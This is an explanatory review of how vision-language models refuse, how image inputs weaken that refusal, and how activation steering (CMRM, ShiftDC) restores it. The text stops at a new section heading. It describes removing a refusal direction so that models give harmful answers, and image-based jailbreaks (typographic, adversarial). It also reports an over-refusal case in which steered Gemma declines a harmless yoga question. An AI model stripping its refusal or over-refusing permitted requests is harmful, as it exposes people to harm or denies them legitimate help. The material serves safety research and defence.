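# Refusal directions and safety steering in vision-language models

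## How vision-language models refuse, and how activations are steered

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. Developers train most chat models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, and this training works fairly well for typed requests. But VLMs often answer harmful requests that they would refuse without an image, and sometimes they refuse harmless ones because an image is present.

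In text-only language models, refusal depends largely on a single direction in the model's internal state, and a researcher with access to that state can strengthen or remove the direction while the model runs. Researchers call this steering, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. It is much less clear whether a direction found on text also controls refusal when the harm is in a picture, or how many harmless pictures a steered model will refuse to respond to. Both questions depend on how an image enters a language model.

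### From image to tokens

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) divides a VLM into three parts, and this division fits nearly all the models discussed below. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of feature vectors, roughly one for each small patch. A projector, usually a very small network, converts these into vectors of the size the language model uses. The language model, or text decoder, then reads the converted vectors along with the request and writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

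The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open models from the Qwen team in which a two-layer network merges each 2×2 block of image features into one visual token. The models also add features from three levels of the encoder to the first three layers of the decoder, which many VLMs do not do. In their predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors enter the decoder's context like the embedding (the vector that represents a token at the decoder's input) of any other token, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). LLaVA-1.5, an older model used in many safety experiments, works similarly. Its projector maps the output of the CLIP image encoder into the decoder's space of word embeddings, according to *Counting Circuits* (2026).

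Images can take up a large share of a model's input. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) counted between 194 and 4,160 image tokens, depending on the model and the size and number of images. A typed request may have a dozen or two tokens.

### Why safety training can miss the image

A VLM is usually built from an existing decoder, and much of that decoder's safety training was on text. D'Incà and colleagues point out that VLMs typically inherit their safety from the decoder and get little safety training of their own, because harmful image-and-text examples are substantially harder to collect than harmful text.

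The training that connects the image encoder to the decoder does not obviously fill the gap. In the first stage of Qwen3-VL's training, the encoder and decoder stay frozen, and only the projector is trained, on about 67 billion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and text-recognition data. This teaches the projector to produce vectors from which the decoder can describe a picture, but it does not require a picture of a weapon to have the same effect on refusal as the word for it. Later stages train all the parts together, but one step of the final training, in which the model learns from a stronger one, uses only text.

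The added training can also damage what the decoder had learned. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) sent the same text-only requests to three VLMs and to the language models they were built from. AdvBench is a set of harmful instructions, and XSTest mixes harmful questions with harmless ones that sound harmful.

| Language model → VLM built on it | AdvBench answered (%) | XSTest harmful answered (%) | XSTest harmless answered (%) |
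|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B → LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3.28 → 6.45 | 9.5 → 26.5 | 74.0 → 91.2 |
| Vicuna-13B → LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.38 → 2.12 | 5.5 → 10.0 | 75.2 → 85.2 |
| Llama-2-7B → MiniGPT-v2 | 0.00 → 19.04 | 3.0 → 16.5 | 68.4 → 88.8 |

The last column shows that the VLMs also answered more of the harmless questions. This seems more like a general reluctance to refuse than a lost ability to tell harmful questions from harmless ones. Zong and colleagues found some harmful examples in the training data and retrained LLaVA without them. That helped, but the retrained 7B model still answered 22.5% of the harmful XSTest questions. *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (2024) also found three VLMs more prone to harmful answers than their underlying language models.

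But forgetting cannot be the whole explanation, because it would affect text and images alike. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which the decoder lost very little safety on text. It also reports that attacks on LLaVA-1.5-13B succeeded 28.36% more often when the harmful content was in the image instead of the text.

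A second explanation is that visual tokens can land in parts of the embedding space that no word occupies and that safety training on text never reached. Text tokens take their embeddings from a fixed table with one row for each vocabulary entry, but visual tokens are not restricted to those values. *GuardAlign* (2026) repeats this account from earlier work. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) reports supporting evidence from Qwen2-VL, where the visual tokens of successful attacks lay further from a set of "unsafe" text directions than those of refused attacks. This is a correlation, and the successful attacks may simply have used more obscure pictures, but it is what one would expect if the projector were failing to preserve information about the danger in an image.

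### Activations and the last input token

Finding where a signal gets lost requires a way to read the decoder's intermediate states. The decoder is a stack of layers, often thirty or more. At each token position it holds a vector of thousands of numbers, and each layer adds another vector to it. An activation is the vector at one position after one layer.

Most decoders process tokens from left to right, so the activation at each position can depend only on that token and the ones before it. Only the activation at the last input token can therefore depend on the whole input, both image and text, and the model uses it to predict the first token of its answer. Chat models wrap each request in a template, a few fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the reply begins, so the last input token usually belongs to the template rather than to the user's text.

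Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, traced how information about danger reaches this point. They built pairs of inputs, one safe and one unsafe, that differ only in one word or one small region of the image. For example, the user asks whether to cross the street, and the traffic light is green in one input and red in the other. They asked three VLMs for a yes-or-no safety verdict. Then they copied activations from the safe run into the unsafe run, one layer and one set of positions at a time, and measured how far this restored the safe verdict. Copying worked at the changed word or region in early layers, at the text that followed in middle layers, and at the last input token from a certain layer onward.

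The same study complicates the explanation that the projector fails to pass on information about danger. In 78 cases a model judged an unsafe image safe, and in 61 of these it correctly answered a direct question about the detail that made the image unsafe. The information had entered the decoder, but it was lost between the image and the text after it, and too little reached the last token. Judging an image's safety when asked is not quite the same as refusing a request, but better vision alone will not fix a VLM that can identify a hazard and still overlook it.

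### Difference in means

The standard way of finding a direction is almost embarrassingly simple. Take two sets of inputs, A and B, that differ in the property of interest. Record the activation h(x) for each input x at a chosen layer and position, average over each set, and subtract:

d = (1/|A|) Σ h(x) over A − (1/|B|) Σ h(x) over B

Dividing this difference in means, d, by its length (the distance between the two averages) gives a unit vector r in the same direction. The projection of an activation h onto r, written r·h, measures how far h lies along that direction.

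The method picks up whatever distinguishes the two sets on average, intended or not. If A holds harmful requests and B harmless ones, r may reflect harmfulness, refusal, or wording that the harmful requests happen to share. Researchers also choose the sets differently. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) contrasts requests that the model refused with requests that it did not, while D'Incà and colleagues keep only the harmful requests that the model refused and the harmless ones that it accepted.

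### Adding and removing a direction

Two operations do most of the work in steering. Adding pushes the activation along the direction with a chosen strength α:

h′ = h + αr

Removing subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the direction and leaves the rest alone:

h′ = h − (r·h)r

A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Let r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and let the activation be h = (2, 1). The projection of h onto r is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. Subtracting this component from h gives (2, 1) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), whose projection onto r is zero. Adding 1.5r to the original h gives (2 + 0.9, 1 + 1.2) = (2.9, 2.2), which raises the projection from 2.0 to 3.5.

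A variant, h′ = h + α(r·h)r, rescales the activation's existing component along r. With α = 1, the example becomes (3.2, 2.6), with a projection of 4.0. With α = −1, the formula removes the component. This is a simple form of adaptive steering because the size of the change depends on the input.

Removing r sets an activation's projection onto r to zero, but harmless requests don't necessarily have a projection of zero. If all activations in a layer have large projections onto r, including those from harmless requests, then a large projection is only weak evidence that a request is harmful. The usual remedy is centering, which means subtracting an average activation before taking the projection.

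### A single direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied these tools to 13 open, text-only chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and at each template token after the instruction, which gave many candidate directions for each model. They then used a smaller validation set to pick the direction that best switched refusal off when removed and on when added, with as little other change as possible.

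They then tested the chosen direction on new requests. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction at every layer and position lowered refusal rates and led the models to produce unsafe answers. Adding the full difference vector at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, for example, Gemma 7B declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

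This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the experimenters changed the activation and the behaviour changed as a result. It does not rule out other contributors to refusal. Arditi and colleagues also made the removal permanent by editing the weights, and tested the edited models on a standard set of 159 harmful requests. Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79.2% of them and Llama-2 7B to 79.9%. Llama's figure was only 22.6% when it also received its default system prompt, a standing instruction that contains explicit safety guidelines. Apparently a written instruction can keep a model from complying even after the direction has been removed.

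Later work has qualified the claim further. According to *Minionese* (2026), *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) found cones of directions, each of which can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) sorted refusals into 11 kinds, including those over safety and those due to a lack of ability, and found a distinct direction for each. Steering along any of these directions still produced much the same trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals. One direction may therefore be enough to turn refusal up or down, even if it is a poor description of everything refusal involves.

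### Harmfulness as a separate signal

Models usually refuse harmful requests, so comparing harmful with harmless requests cannot separate harmfulness from refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, therefore studied harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They read the activations at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole input.

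Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the instruction grouped requests by whether they were harmful, even when the model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the whole input, activations grouped requests by whether the model would refuse them. The first position gives a harmfulness direction, and the second gives a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle.

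Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal alone cannot show that the two directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore wrapped each request in a question asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, such as one about baking a cake, the unsteered model replies "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

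A reader of *llms encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the team's LessWrong post, raised the fair objection that answering "No" to a question is not declining to answer it, so perhaps the refusal direction does not produce real refusal at all. The reply conceded much of this, since the direction may work at a shallow level, by eliciting words that convey refusal in a given context. The objection seems to challenge the name "refusal direction" more than the separation of harmfulness and refusal, which rests on their opposite effects in the test. *HARC* (2026), a later training method, starts from the same separation and tries to couple the two directions.

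Some jailbreaks, prompts written to get around safety training, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact. A detector built on the harmfulness signal caught 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion against the model Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained to spot unsafe content.

Given this distinction, a VLM may answer a harmful request for two reasons. The image may keep the decoder from representing the request as harmful, or the decoder may represent the harm and still not refuse. Steering along the refusal direction could produce a refusal in either case, but it would not by itself help the model decide which images to refuse.

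### Three ways in which harm arrives by image

Typographic images contain the request as written text. The decoder has to read the text from the image, and the danger comes from what the words mean. FigStep, a benchmark that Zong and colleagues used, consists of such images.

In a second kind of attack, the image supplies the harmful subject. The text is vague, such as a question about "this product", and only the image shows which product. A filter that checks the text and image separately may not flag either one. MM-SafetyBench, on which Zou and colleagues measured the rise in attacks on LLaVA, contains many such cases.

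In an adversarial image, an attacker has optimised the pixels to make the model misbehave, though the picture may look ordinary to a person. The harmful request is often stated openly in the text, and the image is meant to weaken the refusal. A method that looks for harmful content in pictures might therefore do well against the first two kinds but miss adversarial images. Benchmarks also mix the types, as HADES does by combining harmful pictures with embedded text and unsafe typed instructions.

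### How researchers count refusals

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers, and the refusal rate is the share that it refuses. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal. XSTest measures it with questions a model should answer, such as how to "shoot a photo", alongside questions it should refuse, such as how to shoot a person. Utility means performance on ordinary tasks, such as accuracy on MMMU, a set of questions about images from many academic subjects. Few questions in such tests come close to a dangerous subject, so a steered model could keep its MMMU score and still refuse to discuss a photograph of a kitchen knife.

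Refusals are commonly identified by keyword matching or by a judge model. Keyword matching looks for stock phrases like "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". It takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it counts a reply that apologises and then complies as a refusal, and it misses refusals in unusual words. A judge model is a second language model that reads the reply and labels it. The labels differ between studies. Arditi and colleagues used a judge to decide whether a reply was safe. Zhang and colleagues used one to sort replies into direct refusals, indirect refusals and answers, and a second judge agreed on refused versus answered for 95.3% of 85,927 replies.

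The choice can change a result considerably. D'Incà and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL on HADES without steering. Keyword matching counted 62.0% of its replies as refusals, while a judge rated 92.0% of them safe. Treating every reply not counted as a refusal as a successful attack gives an attack success rate of 38%, while using the judge's ratings gives 8%. The difference may come from refusals that the keywords missed, as well as from replies that misread the picture or offered only harmless generalities. For InternVL 3.5, keyword matching counted 16.7% of replies as refusals, and the judge rated 62.6% safe. Attack success rates from studies that count differently are therefore hard to compare.

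Even with a good judge, testing only harmful requests is not enough, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. When a model refuses more harmful requests, it may have become better at telling harmful from harmless, or it may just have lowered its refusal threshold, the level of apparent risk at which it refuses. Zhang and colleagues show that attaching even a blank image can move this threshold. Telling the two explanations apart requires a matching set of harmless requests, ideally with images that look risky.

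## Removing the whole shift that an image causes: CMRM

If even a blank image can change whether a model refuses, the content of images cannot be the whole problem. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) proposed an early explanation in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*. They argued that adding an image moves the decoder's activations out of the region that text inputs occupy. Safety training took place in that region, so it works less well outside it. Their remedy, Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation (CMRM), estimates this shift and reverses it while the model runs.

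### Five forms of the same request

Liu and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and ShareGPT4V, all of which join a CLIP image encoder to the language model Vicuna. Their first test set, VLSafe, has 1,110 harmful requests, each with a harmless picture. The text states the harm openly, and a model can answer without using the picture. For the second set, they paired 330 jailbreak prompts from the JailbreakLLMs collection with everyday photographs.

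Each model received the requests in five forms: with the original image, with a blank image, with random noise added to the original image, with a caption in place of the image, and as text alone. Another language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, judged the replies, and the table gives the percentage it rated unsafe.

| Input | LLaVA-7B, VLSafe | LLaVA-7B, JailbreakLLMs | LLaVA-13B, VLSafe | LLaVA-13B, JailbreakLLMs |
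|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 61.53 | 21.52 | 31.80 | 12.42 |
| Blank image | 56.87 | 23.94 | 38.51 | 16.29 |
| Noisy image | 57.21 | 25.76 | 32.88 | 14.77 |
| Caption | 5.52 | 4.85 | 1.25 | 1.82 |
| Text alone | 1.91 | 12.73 | 0.68 | 3.03 |

On VLSafe, a blank image raised the 7B model's unsafe rate nearly as much as the original image did, and it raised the 13B model's rate more. A caption, which conveys some of what the image shows, raised the unsafe rate only slightly. The presence of an image seems to matter much more here than what it depicts.

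The gap is smaller on JailbreakLLMs, partly because these prompts already get around some of the safety training by themselves. The 7B model gave unsafe replies to 21.52% of them with the original image and to 12.73% without any image. A caption lowered the rate to 4.85%, well below that of text alone, which is harder to explain with the theory. Extra words about a harmless scene can evidently change refusal too, so a change in refusal after adding an image need not be due to anything specific to images.

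The harmful content is in the text in both sets, so the comparison shows that an image can weaken a model's refusal of a harmful typed request. It does not test whether the model recognises danger in a picture.

### Where the activations lie

To see how an image changes the model's activations, Liu and colleagues took the top-layer activation at the last input token and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. When they plotted the first two components, the two text-only forms fell in one area and the three forms with images in another, most clearly on VLSafe. Zou and colleagues later found a similar separation at layer 15 of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

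This separation is not very surprising, since an image adds hundreds of tokens to the input. It also doesn't prove that the distance between the clusters causes the unsafe answers. Testing that requires moving the activations back and checking whether the model refuses again.

### Deriving the correction

The derivation uses three activations for each request. Let h_o be the activation with the original image, h_c the activation with a meaningless image, such as a blank one, and h_t the activation with text alone. Liu and colleagues assume that h_o is the sum of an ideal activation h*, which contains the visual information but stays in the region for text, and some fraction α of the shift that a meaningless image causes:

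h_o = h* + α(h_c − h_t)

Solving for h* gives the correction:

h* = h_o + α(h_t − h_c)

Suppose, in one dimension, that text alone gives an activation of 0, a blank image gives 10 and the original image gives 12. With α = 1, the corrected activation is 12 + (0 − 10) = 2. This is close to the text-only value, and the remaining 2 comes from the image's content.

CMRM has two versions. The sample-level version computes h_t − h_c separately for every request by running the model on the text alone and on the text with a meaningless image. The dataset-level version collects these differences over a set of example requests, takes their first principal component at each layer, and applies the same vector to every input. The example requests were a fifth of each harmful set plus some ordinary questions about images. Both versions change the activation at the last token in all layers.

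The published method has a sign error. The final formula subtracts a vector v from h_o, but v is defined as h_t − h_c, which the derivation adds. In the one-dimensional example, subtracting v would give 22 instead of 2, pushing the activation further from text. The minus sign appears in both the 2024 preprint and the version that Liu and colleagues published in 2025 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. They clearly mean addition, since their text describes the vector as "added back" and their plot shows the corrected activations moving towards the text cluster. Han, Seol and colleagues (2026), in *Two Birds, One Projection*, also describe CMRM as steering against the image shift.

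The dataset-level version is also ambiguous, because a principal component defines a line but not which way to move along it or how far, and Liu and colleagues do not explain how they set either. Standard PCA also subtracts the average first, so it would find the direction in which the shifts vary most, which need not be the direction of the average shift. A difference in means would have avoided both problems.

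### Results and cost

The next table gives unsafe rates with the original images (lower is better) and scores on two utility tests (higher is better). ScienceQA consists of multiple-choice science questions. In LLaVA-Bench-Coco, GPT-4 rates open-ended answers about images against reference answers.

| Model and version | VLSafe unsafe (%) | JailbreakLLMs unsafe (%) | ScienceQA | LLaVA-Bench-Coco |
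|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, unsteered | 61.53 | 21.52 | 68.03 | 79.20 |
| Dataset-level | 5.41 | 8.33 | 65.89 | 78.70 |
| Sample-level | 3.15 | 4.55 | 66.14 | 77.30 |
| LLaVA-13B, unsteered | 31.80 | 12.42 | 73.10 | 89.70 |
| Dataset-level | 4.95 | 4.92 | 73.20 | 90.50 |
| Sample-level | 0.79 | 3.03 | 72.65 | 89.60 |
| ShareGPT4V, unsteered | 57.09 | 19.32 | 66.73 | 92.30 |
| Dataset-level | 1.91 | 3.79 | 65.24 | 90.10 |
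| Sample-level | 1.46 | 1.14 | 66.13 | 91.40 |

These reductions are large for a method that involves no training. The 7B model lost about two points on ScienceQA, and the 13B model lost almost nothing. The sample-level version took 26% longer per VLSafe request on the 7B model, but only 2% longer on JailbreakLLMs. Mixing a safety dataset from Zong and colleagues into the 7B model's training lowered the VLSafe rate to 2.03% and raised both utility scores. CMRM's main advantage is therefore that it needs no retraining.

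The method works best when it changes every layer. In a separate test on the 7B model, correcting all 32 layers left 4.32% of VLSafe replies unsafe, while correcting only layers 5 to 24 left 16.94%. The vectors transfer between datasets to some extent. Vectors computed from VLSafe alone reduced the 7B model's unsafe rate on JailbreakLLMs to 6.06%, a lower rate than with vectors computed from the mixed set of examples.

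However, one result implies that CMRM does more than restore the behaviour of the underlying language model. If the correction only undid the effect of the image, the unsafe rate should return to the rate for text alone. With the sample-level version, the 7B model's unsafe rate on JailbreakLLMs was 4.55%, far below the 12.73% for text alone.

In an example from the appendix, the unsteered 7B model explained how to cause collisions when asked how to use skis to hurt people. With the dataset-level correction at α = 1, it gave general advice on skiing responsibly. With the sample-level correction at the same strength, it replied, "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what you mean." That reply is harmless, but it looks more like confusion than a refusal, and a measure that counts only unsafe replies would score the two the same. At α = 2, even the dataset-level correction produced "I am not sure about something",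 and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that too strong a correction pushes activations outside the decoder's normal range.

### What else the shift may contain

Subtracting the whole difference between h_o and h_t would turn the activation into the one for text alone, so the picture would no longer influence it. CMRM avoids this by estimating the shift from a meaningless image, on the assumption that such an image contributes no visual information. But a model can describe a blank image as blank, so its activation presumably contains some visual information. If the model also uses the shift's direction to represent something about real pictures, a fixed correction along that direction will distort that information.

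Zou and colleagues similarly object that the image shift includes visual meaning the model needs, and their own method removes only the component related to safety. CMRM's small utility losses suggest that removing the whole shift does limited harm at α = 1, perhaps because the correction doesn't change the activations at the image tokens, so later tokens can still use them.

Han and colleagues argue that the shift harms ordinary performance as well as safety. They computed the shift that a blank image causes for many requests, found the 32 main directions among these shifts, and removed all of them from the last input token at the final layer. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, this reduced attack success on MM-SafetyBench from 38.86% to 5.09%. It also raised the score on MM-Vet, a test of open-ended questions about images, from 41.91 to 43.98, so removing directions associated with images does not necessarily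 damage vision.

But the CMRM experiments also cast doubt on the idea that an image shifts activations the same way for every request. With directions estimated only from MME, a set of harmless yes-or-no questions about images, attack success on MM-SafetyBench fell only from 38.56% to 36.54%. With directions estimated only from MM-SafetyBench requests, it fell to 7.10%. If a blank image caused the same shift whatever the request, the choice of requests should hardly matter. The directions that restored refusal probably also reflect something about harmful requests.

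Han and colleagues also ran CMRM itself on the same model and got much weaker results than the original paper. Attack success fell from 38.86% to 25.02% on MM-SafetyBench and from 39.06% to 32.30% on HADES. They blame the difficulty of choosing α when the size of the shift varies between inputs. The type of attack may matter too, since the harmful content in these benchmarks is often in the image, while in VLSafe it is in the text.

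### Comparing the shift with a random direction

Any sufficiently large change to an activation might disrupt a model enough to stop it answering, whichever direction the change takes. Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, tested this possibility directly. They averaged the shift caused by harmless images and subtracted it at a single layer:

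h′ = h − s(x)r

Here r is the unit vector along the average shift, and s(x) is the length of the shift that a harmless image causes for request x. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length. They did this at three layers in each of five VLMs, using harmful requests that the model refused when given as text alone.

At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model refused 15.9% of 63 such requests when they came with an attack image. Subtracting the average shift raised this to 61.9%, while subtracting the random direction left it at 15.9%. The average shift clearly outperformed the random direction in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and layer, or in 11 after correcting for multiple comparisons. These results provide causal evidence, which the PCA plots could not, that the direction of the change matters and not just its size.

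The size of the benefit is much less certain. A second run on the same model and layer, which included the requests used to estimate the shift, gave a refusal rate of 34.9% instead of 61.9%. The average gain also shrank from 41 percentage points to 8 when Yin and colleagues rescored the replies with a judge model instead of keyword matching. The judge counted deflections as refusals, so between 81% and 95% of the unsteered replies already passed, leaving far fewer failures for steering to fix. The average shift still beat the random direction in 13 of 15 combinations.

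Subtracting the shift also wasn't always the best option. Telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to ignore the image raised its refusal rate to 70.8%, while subtraction reached 64.6% at the best of the three layers. The same instruction did not help LLaVA-1.5-7B. The shift is specific to each model. LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B have activations with the same number of dimensions, but their average shifts were almost at right angles, and swapping them restored essentially no refusals.

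Yin and colleagues also compared the image shift with a direction computed from text alone, by contrasting requests a model refused with requests it answered. They call steering along this text direction "CMRM-like", although their image shift is more similar to CMRM. The cosine similarity between the image shift and the text direction averaged 0.35 and was positive in all 15 combinations, which they interpret as a shared movement from refusal towards compliance. An image may therefore weaken refusal partly along the same direction that text does, but most of the shift is in other directions.

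Removing the shift is unlikely to help a model tell harmful images from harmless ones. In the same experiments, attack and harmless images shifted activations in similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.75 and 0.99. Subtracting the average shift could therefore make a model more cautious about both. Accuracy on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, mostly stayed within the margin of error, but neither Yin and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues counted refusals of harmless requests that look risky.

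CMRM also assumes that images make models less likely to refuse. Zhang and colleagues found that a blank image made models stricter in 10 of 22 settings and looser in 7. If an image makes a model stricter, reversing the shift could weaken refusal instead of restoring it.

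## Removing only the safety part of the shift: ShiftDC and JRS-Rem

In February 2025, Zou and colleagues proposed ShiftDC, a narrower correction than CMRM. It removes only the part of the shift that makes a request look safer. They think an image keeps the model from recognising that a request is harmful. A year later, *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced JRS-Rem, which uses almost the same arithmetic but a different direction, because Wei and colleagues think the model recognises the harm and still fails to refuse.

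### Safety probes on text and on images

Zou and colleagues studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. Their harmful inputs were 160 requests from MM-SafetyBench in which the typed text is innocuous and the harm is in the image. Each request had three versions, one with a generated picture, one with a typographic image, and one with a combination of the two. The harmless inputs were 160 ordinary questions about photographs from LLaVA's training data. Zou and colleagues also made typographic versions of these, so the presence of text in an image could not by itself distinguish harmful inputs from harmless ones.

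They also made a text-only version of every input by replacing the image with a caption written by the VLM. At each layer, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that labels an activation using a weighted sum of its values, to tell safe from unsafe inputs at the last token. Probes trained and tested on the text versions reached about 90% accuracy in the middle layers, while those trained and tested on the image versions reached only about 65%. Guessing would give 50%.

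When Zou and colleagues applied the text-trained probes to image inputs, accuracy fell to about 60%. The probes labelled about 95% of the safe image inputs as safe, but also about 70% of the unsafe ones. Images seemed to move harmful requests to the safe side of a boundary the model had learned from text.

To measure this movement, Zou and colleagues subtracted the mean for harmful inputs from the mean for harmless ones, using the text versions. The result, s, is a harmfulness direction with its sign reversed, so moving along s should make a request look safer. They compared s with the average shift from the caption version of an input to its image version. The cosine similarity between the two was above 0.7 for attacks that succeeded and below 0.2 for attacks that failed. It was also positive for blank images.

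This correlation is less informative than it looks, because s may partly be a direction from refusing to answering. The model refuses most of the harmful text inputs and answers the harmless ones. If s does partly track this difference, successful attacks lie further along it simply because the model answers them. A later test by Zou and colleagues counts against this explanation. After applying ShiftDC, they asked several VLMs whether requests were harmful, and accuracy on image inputs rose to about the level for text. In text-only experiments by Zhao and colleagues, adding a harmfulness direction changed such judgements, while adding a refusal direction generally did not. So s probably has both a harmfulness component and a refusal component.

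### How ShiftDC works

ShiftDC needs s in advance, at every layer it will correct. For each new input, it then does the following:

1. The VLM reads the request and the image and writes a caption of the image.
2. The VLM reads the request again with the caption in place of the image, which gives a last-token activation h_c at each layer.
3. The VLM reads the original input, which gives the activation h_v. The image-induced shift is m = h_v − h_c.
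4. ShiftDC projects m onto s and subtracts the result from h_v:

ĥ = h_v − [(m·s) / (s·s)] s

Suppose s = (3, 4), the caption version gives (−2, −1), and the image version gives (0, 3). The shift is m = (2, 4). Its dot product with s is 6 + 16 = 22, and s·s is 25, so the safety part of the shift is 22/25 × (3, 4) = (2.64, 3.52). Subtracting this from (0, 3) gives (−2.64, −0.52).

An activation's safety coordinate is how far it lies in the safe direction, calculated as its dot product with s divided by the length of s, which is 5. The coordinate is (−6 − 4)/5 = −2 for the caption version and 12/5 = 2.4 for the image version. After the correction, the image version's coordinate is (−7.92 − 2.08)/5 = −2, the same as the caption's.

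For any image, taking the dot product of the formula with s gives ĥ·s = h_v·s − m·s = h_c·s. ShiftDC therefore replaces the image version's safety coordinate with the caption version's and keeps everything else from the image. If the caption leaves out the harm, the correction can't put it back. A VLM that mistakes a detergent pod on a child's saucer for a sweet will probably caption it as a sweet, and the corrected activation will then look as safe as a request about sweets.

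The replacement works in both directions, so when a request looks more dangerous with an image than with the image's caption, ShiftDC makes it look safer. This could prevent some over-refusal, but it could also discard correct evidence of danger in the image.

### What the caption contributes

Zou and colleagues compared ShiftDC with a simplified form of an earlier defence, ECSO, which in this form gives the model the caption instead of the image. The table shows attack success rates (%) for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first three rows are from MM-SafetyBench.

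| Attack | Unsteered | Caption instead of image | ShiftDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated picture | 45.4 | 40.3 | 38.0 |
| Typographic image | 69.3 | 43.0 | 39.7 |
| Picture with text | 70.5 | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| FigStep (typographic) | 62.4 | 9.7 | 8.5 |

Most of the improvement on typographic images comes from the caption. This makes sense because a caption can repeat the request written in the image, and the decoder has learned to refuse such requests as text. The projection mainly adds utility. Replacing images with captions lowered LLaVA's MM-Vet score from 30.5 to 25.4, while ShiftDC kept it at 30.4 and barely changed scores on MME.

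ShiftDC's results on MM-SafetyBench vary sharply by subject, which the averages don't show. Five of the benchmark's 13 scenarios concern political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice, where a model is expected to decline or to say that it isn't qualified. LLaVA answered more than 80% of these questions even when they were given as text. With ShiftDC, it still answered at least 95% of the typographic requests in four of the five scenarios. In the other eight scenarios, which include fraud and malware, ShiftDC reduced the average share of typographic requests that LLaVA answered from 52.7% to 9.6%. Zou and colleagues expected a result like this, because ShiftDC can only restore refusals that the decoder already gives when a request is text.

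The results for generated pictures fit poorly with the theory that images make requests look safer. When the pictures contained no written text, LLaVA-1.5-7B had an average attack success rate of 45.4%, lower than the 49.2% for plain text questions. The rate rose in some scenarios, such as illegal activity (from 10.2% to 25.1%), but fell from 59.6% to 18.8% for malware. It is hard to specify a piece of malware with a picture, so the model may often have failed to work out what the user wanted. MiniGPT-4 and ShareGPT4V also had lower average rates with generated pictures than with text. The large rise in attack success in these tests came from typographic images.

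The scoring probably makes every defence look more effective than it is. Zou and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a long list, which includes "illegal", "harmful" and "However". A reply that gives full instructions and then adds that the activity is illegal would therefore count as safe.

ShiftDC also slows responses, raising the average time on MM-SafetyBench from 0.34 to 0.60 seconds per response. Zou and colleagues describe the added computation as two forward passes, one for the caption and one for the caption version's activation, but the VLM needs a forward pass for each token of the caption it writes. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, correcting all 32 layers worked worst, and starting in the middle layers worked best.

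To check for false alarms, Zou and colleagues asked steered models whether requests from three harmless datasets were harmful. Wrong "yes" answers rose by at most 1.6 percentage points. These datasets contain ordinary questions about images, though, so a comparison with AdaShield is more useful. AdaShield is a written instruction to examine the image and refuse unsafe requests. It moved activations towards the unsafe side for both harmful and harmless inputs, which is consistent with a lower refusal threshold.

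ShiftDC seems less effective against adversarial images. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attacks on Qwen2.5-VL with ShiftDC succeeded 10.31% of the time on MM-SafetyBench, but 15.7% and 19.73% of the time on two sets of images with optimised pixels. Yin and colleagues tested a defence they call "ShiftDC-like", though it uses no captions and subtracts the difference between the average shifts for attack images and for harmless images. It raised refusal by 68.8 percentage points at a late layer of Qwen2-VL-2B and lowered it by 9.2 points at an early layer of Pixtral-12B. These results are better evidence of how much such directions vary between models than of how well ShiftDC works.

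### A direction from refused to answered requests

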